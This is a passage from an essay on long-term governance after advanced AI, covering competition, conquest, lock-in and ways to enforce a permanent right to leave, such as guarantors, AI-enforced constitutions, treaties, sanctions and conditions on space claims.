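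One objection is that many practices survive today even though they seem to put countries at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of the many countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which are generally more dangerous. But technology has changed so fast in recent centuries that selection has had little time to remove such practices. Selection would have much longer if technology stopped changing.

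Lock-in alone does not prevent an evolutionary future. Birch's constitution might preserve leisure and privacy perfectly for a thousand years, but a harsher polity might still conquer it or take everything around it.

### Rivals who cannot agree to stop

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) that coordination may solve some of these problems but not others. If Alder and Birch each spend 20% of their output on weapons, and neither would be less safe if both spent 5%, each wastes 15% of its output. Each has a reason to agree to limits if it can check that the other complies. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about avoiding this sort of waste.

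Carlsmith is more worried about rivals whose values give them an advantage. A polity that wants to fill the galaxy with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with happy people both have to gather resources first, so each can copy the other's strategy until it is time to use those resources. But Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner. Other polities could not match them without destroying what they wanted the galaxy for, and could not negotiate a slower race because locusts value speed itself.

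Small differences in speed would matter a lot if whoever arrives first keeps the territory. A ship traveling at about 90% of the speed of light takes 1.1 million years to reach a galaxy a million light-years away. A ship 1% faster would arrive 11,000 years earlier.

Less extreme values can be a disadvantage too. A government that refuses to lie or torture gives up some strategies, and one with fragile human residents has to protect them. Carlsmith adds that agents who do not mind their values changing can save the resources that preventing it would take. Competition might therefore work against locked-in polities in general, because they have to use resources to check and reset the AI systems that enforce their rules.

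He does not think unrestrained competition would necessarily be worthless. Locusts would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight, and any intelligent being that can reflect on itself may be conscious. An Effective Altruism Forum commenter on Carlsmith's talk guesses that ignoring locusts entirely would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, but thinks serious countermeasures would be necessary if space does not favor defenders enough.

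Countermeasures would require somebody to forbid the creation of certain minds or limit how fast others may grow, and Carlsmith warns that this could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, which need not be a world government. A singleton could stop locusts, but it could also impose Alder's ban on Birch.

### Dropping safeguards to keep up

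Fear of falling behind can change governments' policies long before anyone reaches another star. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up AI safety rules to win a technological race. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Supporters said that without it, the United States would lose the race to China.

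Companies can also threaten to move to press governments into weakening rules, a form of regulatory arbitrage. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI law. The EU adopted the law the following year, and OpenAI stayed.

Abiri argues that deregulation does not bring a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also cites a review that found environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. If he is right, countries could race to the bottom just because their leaders believe rules are holding them back, and none of them would gain an advantage. His argument is weaker if a lead of a few months in AI can compound, as Davidson thinks it might.

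A locked constitution could protect Birch from this kind of pressure. If it required safety tests for every new AI system, no company could get rid of the tests by threatening to leave. But the company might still move to Alder, and Birch would be unable to relax the tests even if Alder became strong enough to invade.

### A world without conquest

Under defense-dominance, Birch would not have to worry about invasion. Assadi suggests that remote islands once gave hunter-gatherers similar safety. Farmers could not reach the Andaman Islands until ships improved, so the islanders kept hunting and gathering after farming had replaced it on the continents. A polity that nobody can conquer could similarly choose short working days or strict limits on population, even if these made it poorer than its neighbors.

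Assadi mentions the idea that groups might compete as hard as necessary until they are safe, and only then live as they want to. But competing might change what they want before then.

The end of conquest would also remove a brutal form of correction. The Khmer Rouge killed perhaps 1.7 million Cambodians, about a fifth of the population, in less than four years. The killing ended in January 1979, when the Vietnamese army drove them from power. Tanzania's army overthrew Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, three months later. Both invaders were acting mainly in response to attacks on their own territory, rather than to save the victims. But nobody inside Cambodia or Uganda seemed able to remove the regime. If Cambodia had been impossible to invade, the killing would have gone on longer.

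| Polity | If others can conquer it and it can conquer others | If nobody can conquer anybody |
|---|---|---|
| Cruel and weak | A neighbor may overthrow its rulers | Lasts |
| Cruel and strong | May expand | Keeps what it has |
| Kind and weak | A neighbor may absorb it | Lasts |
| Kind and strong | May expand, or free people elsewhere | Keeps what it has |

The end of conquest therefore improves the world if strong polities tend to be worse than weak ones, and harms it if they tend to be better. Recent history offers some evidence that they tend to be better. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies won about three-quarters of the wars they fought after 1815, which they attributed partly to better soldiers and to leaders who chose wars more carefully. Other scholars dispute these explanations, and robot armies would remove any advantage from motivated soldiers.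 Carlsmith also points out that a century of success for liberal societies covers only a small sample of the political systems that might exist.

On balance, I think it would be better if conquest became impossible, as long as decent polities held a large share of the world when it did. While conquest is possible, one cruel polity might take everything, leaving nobody to oppose it. Without conquest, the decent polities would at least last, but people in the cruel ones could no longer hope for a foreign army to free them.

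### Migration, trade and unclaimed resources

Polities that could not conquer each other could still compete for residents. But if distance protects them, it will also keep migrants away. Migration should work best between polities that are close together and safe for some other reason, as nuclear powers on Earth may be. Assadi notes that the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other within tens of billions of years, after which no one could migrate between them.

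Trade would reward polities that make things others want, but it is a weak way to replace bad polities. Both sides usually gain from trade, so Alder would get richer too, and Birch would pull ahead only if it gained more. Trade might also fade as technology advances. Polities would rarely find it worth sending heavy goods between stars, and could transmit designs instead. Once polities had invented everything important, they would have few new designs to sell, though people might still pay for foreign music or stories.

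Growth into unclaimed resources could change the balance much more, even if nobody left Alder. But it would favor whichever polity launched first, and launching early has little to do with governing well. While one polity spent a century consulting its people about how to settle the galaxy, a rival could send a probe to every star. The race could also end soon after it began, because the probes might need very little energy to launch.

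Once every star had an owner, polities could still grow by using what they had more efficiently. Birch might invent computers that support twice as many digital minds with the same energy, and so double its population without taking anything from Alder. This growth would also end, at the latest when Birch's computers became as efficient as physics allows.

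## Who could enforce a right to leave everywhere?

However large Birch grows, Alder's government can still close its border and keep Alder's believers in. Under international law, people may leave any country, but nobody can make a determined government obey that law. Several writers have imagined worlds in which each community makes its own rules but cannot stop anyone from leaving, though they disagree about who would keep the borders open.

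### Three designs

The philosopher Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a framework in which any group may found a community on any plan, as long as its members stay by choice. He thought nobody could design the best society in advance, so people should try many and leave the ones they dislike. Bad communities would lose members, while good ones would attract newcomers and imitators. An idea that failed once could be tried again when conditions changed, which rarely happens in biological evolution.

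The communities could be much less free than the framework. One might ban certain books, and a commune could require members to give up their wages or leave. Nozick thought the framework amounted to a minimal state. Its central authority would stop communities from seizing each other's people or property, settle their disputes, and enforce each person's right to leave.

Chandran Kukathas relies much less on a central authority in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures society as a group of island communities that tolerate each other, where no government has the job of making them just. Nobody may force a person to stay in a community, but others don't have to help her leave. According to the blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas denies that Nozick's framework is equivalent to a minimal state. He thinks Nozick was wrong to reject anarchy, because people could achieve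 Nozick's utopia only outside a state.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the central government a larger role in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In his story, a wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and offers a free ship to any group big enough to start a colony. The wizard then unites the colonies under a government called UniGov, whose army stops them from invading or polluting each other. UniGov also has embassies, where anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket to another island.

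| | Nozick | Kukathas | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who guarantees exit | A minimal central authority | Nobody in particular | UniGov and its army |
| Who pays for it | The person leaving, unless a contract says otherwise | The person leaving | UniGov, out of taxes |
| What happens to children | They must learn about other communities, but he leaves open how | Parents and the community decide | UniGov teaches every child a compulsory class |
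| What a community may forbid | Almost anything except leaving | Almost anything except leaving | Almost anything except leaving and the class |

Kukathas accepts that some islands would leave children illiterate, arrange their marriages or deny them ordinary medical care. Okin objects that the freedom to leave is least useful to those who most need it, and her objection applies most strongly to Kukathas's design. In Alexander's design, children take a class about the other islands and how to reach the nearest UniGov official. The list of islands starts with a capital that admits anybody, so a person always has somewhere to go. But a community may block any outside information it does not want, so everything an adult knows about the world beyond her island might come from a class she took as a child.

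Communities can also change after people have settled in them. Nozick noticed that "if you don't like it, don't join" is a better answer to a newcomer than "leave" is to someone who has spent her life there. He suggested that members could sign a contract entitling them to compensation if the community changed in specified ways, and could use the money to move. A locked constitution offers newcomers similar protection, since they know the rules will stay the same. But it doesn't protect their children, who never chose those rules.

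A person who leaves may owe something to those who stay. Nozick asked what should happen if the community paid for her education on the understanding that she would work there, or if she has family duties or faces punishment for a crime. He did not settle these questions, and a ruler could use any of these obligations as an excuse to stop her leaving. In 1972 the Soviet Union began to charge emigrants for their higher education, and the charge could equal several years' wages. Alexander worries about people who use good public schools and then move to avoid the taxes, but he would have them pay higher taxes in their new homes. Taxing people's income after they leave is much safer for them than demanding payment before departure, which can trap them for life.

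### The guarantor dilemma

UniGov works because its founder has overwhelming power and no wish to rule. If anyone coerces a person to stay, even by threatening her family, UniGov burns down the city. A real guarantor would also need the power to defeat any polity that closed its border, which would make it close to a world government. If a small group captured it, or its AI systems locked in bad values, people might have nowhere left to go. But without a guarantor, any polity that shuts its people in is protected by the advantage defenders have in a defense-dominant world.

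The severity of this dilemma depends on how much technology favors defense. Suppose there are 100 equally rich polities, each spending 5% of its output on defense. As before, the ratio is what an attacker must spend for each dollar the defender spends.

| Ratio of attack to defense costs | Cost of opening one polity, as a share of world output |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 200 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 100% |

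At a ratio of 10, the polities could give the guarantor just enough money to open any one border. Defeating 20 polities that resisted together would take 10% of world output, so this guarantor would be too weak to rule the world. It is probably the safest kind, though it could still conquer polities one at a time if they did not help each other. At a ratio of 200, opening even one polity would take 10% of world output, and at 2,000 no guarantor could do it.

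Nozick set this problem aside, saying he had nothing special to add to existing work on federations and checks and balances. One possible check is Deudney's remedy for nuclear weapons, requiring several separate authorities to agree before anyone can use them. If the guarantor's army needed the consent of five polities, one bad ruler could not turn it on the world. But if one of the five were a friend of Alder's, it could veto every rescue.

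People would have good reason to fight for influence over the guarantor. The essay *exit voice and empire* (2014) argues that when one group is hugely dominant, people gain more by shifting it slightly toward their own views than by starting something new. UniGov's class reaches every child on every island, so a religion might win more converts by influencing the syllabus than by founding its own community. The essay also points out that empires have to accommodate differences because they rule many peoples. Some were very tolerant, and Jewish tradition remembers Darius and Alexander the Great fondly. But ancient emperors could not watch every household, and they needed local people to collect taxes and keep order. A guarantor with loyal AI systems would have less need to be tolerant.

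### Writing the right into each polity's AI

A guarantor would not need to defeat Alder if Alder's own guards let people leave. The founders could include a right to leave in the constitution that their AI systems enforce. If a later ruler ordered the border closed, the police robots would refuse, just as they would refuse an order to stop enforcing the ban on the religion.

Somebody would have to check that the rule bound every system that could stop a person from leaving, including those that issue passports and those that train later systems. Suppose Alder has 10,000 robot guards, and 100 of them have secret orders to turn people back. If inspectors could read a robot's goals and tested 300 robots at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. But if Alder kept the 100 in an undeclared warehouse, the inspectors could test every declared robot and find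 nothing. Alder might also refuse inspections, because anyone who can read its guards' goals may learn how to defeat them.

A ruler has the most reason to agree to an enforced right to leave before lock-in, while he still needs people. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that helps explain why. In this model, a rich elite that fears a revolution promises to share its wealth. The poor expect the elite to break the promise once the danger has passed, so they may revolt anyway. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because the vote is hard to take back. An AI-enforced right to leave could work the same way. If Alder's engineers expect the border to close in ten years, they have reason to leave now, but if they know it can never close, they can stay and see how Alder turns out. A ruler who needs engineers for those ten years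 may therefore gain by guaranteeing the right to leave permanently.

Automation would weaken this bargain, but a ruler who no longer needs his residents loses little by letting them go. So he might grant a right to leave in exchange for a small favor from another polity, unless he had some other reason to keep people in.

Nozick distinguished three kinds of utopians. Existential utopians only want their way of life to exist somewhere, missionary utopians hope to persuade everyone to adopt it, and imperialistic utopians are willing to force everyone into it. The first two kinds could accept his framework. If Alder's rulers think believers who leave will lose their souls, they might resemble the third kind in how they treat their own people.

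A ruler could follow the wording of the rule and still defeat its purpose. He might bring criminal charges against everyone who applied to leave, or let adults go but not their children. He might censor all news of Birch, or design residents who would never want to go there. Alder's constitution also cannot make Birch admit anyone, so the right would be much more valuable if several polities promised to accept each other's emigrants.

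### Treaties that armies obey

AI might make such promises binding. Countries today have no higher authority to hold them to their treaties, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two ways AI could enforce them. Two countries could verifiably constrain their automated armies to obey a treaty, or rely on a third-party "treaty bot", an AI system built to enforce it.

Alder and Birch might agree that each will let people leave, admit the other's emigrants and never send agents after them. In his Forethought essay on lock-in, MacAskill says both countries would need to verify that all of their military and law-enforcement AI systems and robots were aligned with the treaty. He thinks this should be possible in principle, if researchers learn to understand an AI system by examining its neural weights. Each country's own AI systems and robots would then enforce the treaty, so a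 strong defense would no longer protect a ruler who broke it.

The inspectors would have to finish before the polities spread out. If Alder had settled a star 4.2 light-years from Birch, news of a violation would take 4.2 years to reach Birch, and any reply would take at least as long. The settlers would need to bring the enforcing AI and a way to check every system they built after arriving.

MacAskill thinks some AI-enforced treaties would appeal to both sides because they would avoid the waste of war and economic conflict. Alder's rulers may care little about emigration in itself, but they might accept it in return for a promise that Birch would never attack them or seize their territory. This argument is weaker in a defense-dominant world, where Alder is already safe. A treaty, like the constitutional right, is therefore easier to get while rulers still have something to fear.

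Goldstein and Salib's doubts about AI-backed commitments are reasonable within a liberal country, where people can rely on contracts and courts. They are less convincing for commitments between Alder and Birch, which have no common court. A dissident in Alder would also have good reason to want a promise her rulers cannot take back.

The same strength makes treaties dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an agreement could persist even if both parties came to regret it. They add that a country could irrevocably commit itself without anyone else's consent, for example to retaliate after an attack even if doing so would cause it great harm. Alder could use this technology to commit itself to attack any polity that sheltered Alder's emigrants. If it did so before Birch signed a treaty, Birch would have to choose between turning refugees away and fighting a war that Alder could not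 call off.

Someone also has to interpret the treaty. Birch might say that a believer awaiting trial for illegal worship has a right to leave, while Alder says she must first serve her sentence. If the two sides' AI systems disagree, their armies may end up in a standoff. If a single treaty bot decides such cases for all polities, and every army obeys it, the bot is again close to a world government. Polities could reduce this danger by limiting the bot's authority to departures and requiring human judges from several polities to approve any new interpretation.

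### Trade sanctions

Polities that cannot inspect each other's armies could still refuse to trade with any that stop people from leaving. In 1973, while the US Congress was considering a penalty of this kind, the Soviet Union stopped charging emigrants for their education. The resulting law, the Jackson–Vanik amendment, denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration.

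The results were mixed. About 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973, but only about 13,000 in 1975, after the law had passed and the Soviet government had rejected its conditions. The number rose to about 51,000 in 1979 and fell below 1,000 in 1984, although the law had not changed. Relations between the superpowers seem to have mattered more than the law. The threat worked better against Romania, which depended more on American trade terms. Romania announced its own education charge for emigrants in 1982 and dropped it the next year, after President Reagan said he would withdraw those terms.

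Sanctions require much less verification than treaties. Outsiders can count arrivals and interview them, though they may never hear from people who were afraid to apply. A ruler will give in if he values the lost trade more than the closed border. Suppose Alder's rulers gain $300 million a year from trade with each of ten polities, and $2 billion a year from keeping the border closed. They would open it if seven partners stopped trading, which would cost them $2.1 billion a year, but not if six did. Each partner would be tempted to leave the sanctions to others and keep its own profits. If the remaining partners took over part of the lost trade, seven might not be enough.

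A polity whose AI systems can make everything it needs would lose little from an embargo, and there may be hardly any trade to cut off between distant stars. Sanctions may also hurt residents more than rulers. Other polities could instead pay for people's release, as West Germany did for about 34,000 East German political prisoners between 1963 and 1989. Payments help people immediately, but they can give a ruler a reason to take more prisoners.

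### Conditions on the first claims in space

When polities divide up space, they will probably want each other to recognize their claims to star systems. If they agreed to recognize a claim only when the claimant guaranteed a right to leave, even rulers who were secure at home might have a reason to guarantee it.

*How to Make the Future Better*, another MacAskill essay for Forethought, suggests how polities could attach an exit condition, though it does not propose one. Any new space law or treaty could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or for ownership of anything there. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance, since few people expect to need it soon. Governments could also agree to rules that take effect only after some trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. They would not need to agree on when that would happen,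 and none could be sure of being ahead when it did.

He also argues, in discussing superintelligence, that the leading power has a reason to share: a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. This is true for a ruler who would be nearly as happy with 80% of the stars as with all of them. A ruler who values each additional star equally would be indifferent between the two options, although he might still share to avoid a war.

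Verification would have to begin at the launch site. A one-kilogram probe at 99% of the speed of light has about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, roughly what the world now uses in eight hours. Others could probably see a launcher that large being built. But after AGI, a rich polity could launch many probes, and inspectors would have to count them and examine the software on each one. If Alder's probes reached another star without the exit rule, no one could easily take the star back. The rule would therefore work only if the AI systems on board already obeyed it.

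Polities might do better to reserve some territory for people who leave. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so setting aside 1% would provide a billion refuges. An AI caretaker could hold each one, with instructions to admit anyone who arrived and let them govern themselves. Defense-dominance would help, because a caretaker could keep Alder out without being able to conquer it. The refuges would give people an open place to go, as Alexander's capital does, without a UniGov that can burn cities. But they would not get anyone out of Alder, and the caretakers would have to reach the reserved stars first.

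Goldstein and Salib are wary of elaborate rules for space. They think that common ownership weakens people's incentive to put resources to use, and that dividing resources among too many owners lets a few block every project. They prefer clear, medium-sized property rights, even if the first to arrive gets them. An exit condition need not conflict with such rights. In England, a farmer can own a field that a public footpath crosses, and whoever buys the field must keep the path open. But English courts enforce that duty, and polities in space would need a substitute for those courts.

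The time to agree may be short. MacAskill expects widespread space settlement to start perhaps only a few years after people realize it is coming.

### A federation with weaker rules at the top

Goldstein and Salib imagine a civilization that has settled a vast region of space and is governed in federated levels. Levels that cover more people require less of them. A town might regulate its buildings in detail and a planet might run its own courts, while the broadest level sets only the ground rules for peaceful relations. Some planets would govern themselves with little outside influence.

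A right to leave would fit well at the federation's broadest level, which would have the fewest rules. Polities that disagree about religion, property and democracy might all accept this one, especially if they could leave the federation's other agreements. But enforcing it could be one of the hardest jobs in the federation. To protect an eight-year-old in Alder who will one day want to leave, the federation might have to inspect her school, her news and the AI that teaches her.

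Goldstein and Salib do not explain how the broadest level would compel a polity that stopped cooperating, so their federation still faces the guarantor dilemma. The federation might also be hard to govern democratically. They warn that if every AI has a vote, whoever can pay for the most computers can create the most voters. Suppose the federation has a billion voters and Alder creates two billion loyal digital minds. Alder could then repeal the right to leave by majority vote. Giving each polity one vote would stop this, but Alder could respond by splitting into a hundred polities. A federation would therefore need to prevent an ordinary majority from changing its voting rules, and perhaps also the right to leave.

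### Is a permanent exit rule a kind of lock-in?

A right that no majority can repeal is itself a form of lock-in. It would permanently rule out any society whose members wanted to bind themselves and their descendants to stay together.

Nozick asked whether we should want a framework that could never become compulsory. He concluded that we should, because it would be fixed only at a very general level and would leave room for very different ways of life. He would even let a person sell himself into slavery, but not sell anyone else. If a whole generation signed away its freedom, the framework would return when their children came of age. With AI, it might never return, because parents could design children who would sign away their freedom too.

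The rules needed to protect a right to leave might also expand. MacAskill warns in the lock-in essay that minimal moral norms could lead, step by step, to much more complete lock-in. The enforcers might first require honest news, because people cannot use a right to leave if they do not know about other places. They might then require schools that prepare children to live elsewhere, and later forbid parents from designing children who could never want to leave. Each step would make the right easier to use but give the enforcers more control over how people live.

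Fixing the exact wording would prevent this growth but could make the rule useless. A rule written in 2030 that lets "every human being" leave might exclude digital minds. Even if it included them, Alder could send out a copy of Mira, keep the original and claim to have obeyed.

One compromise is to make the rule temporary. In a letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to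 join.

But an exit right that expires is least safe where people need it most, because Alder's rulers could decline to renew it. Even if each renewal had a 95% chance of success, a right that came up for renewal every 20 years would have only about a 60% chance of lasting 200 years. It would be safer to make the right permanent and let the enforcers' powers expire. An AI institution could do this, since Finnveden and colleagues write in their Forethought report that such institutions could pursue their goals faithfully until those goals required them to stop. The risk is that the inspectors' powers might lapse just as Alder began to hide its guards.

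The best reply to the objection is that some things must stay fixed if others are to remain open. This builds on Finnveden and colleagues' point that liberal democracy may need some stability to survive. Germany's 1949 constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but leaves later voters free to change almost everything else. Goldstein and Salib similarly value democracy partly because it includes ways to change other institutions, and even how people vote.

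This reply only partly supports a right to leave. The right keeps choices open for each person, but Alder could obey it forever without changing its laws. To keep Alder itself open to change, a permanent rule would also have to protect free speech and free elections there. Far fewer rulers would sign such a rule, and it would require even more inspection.
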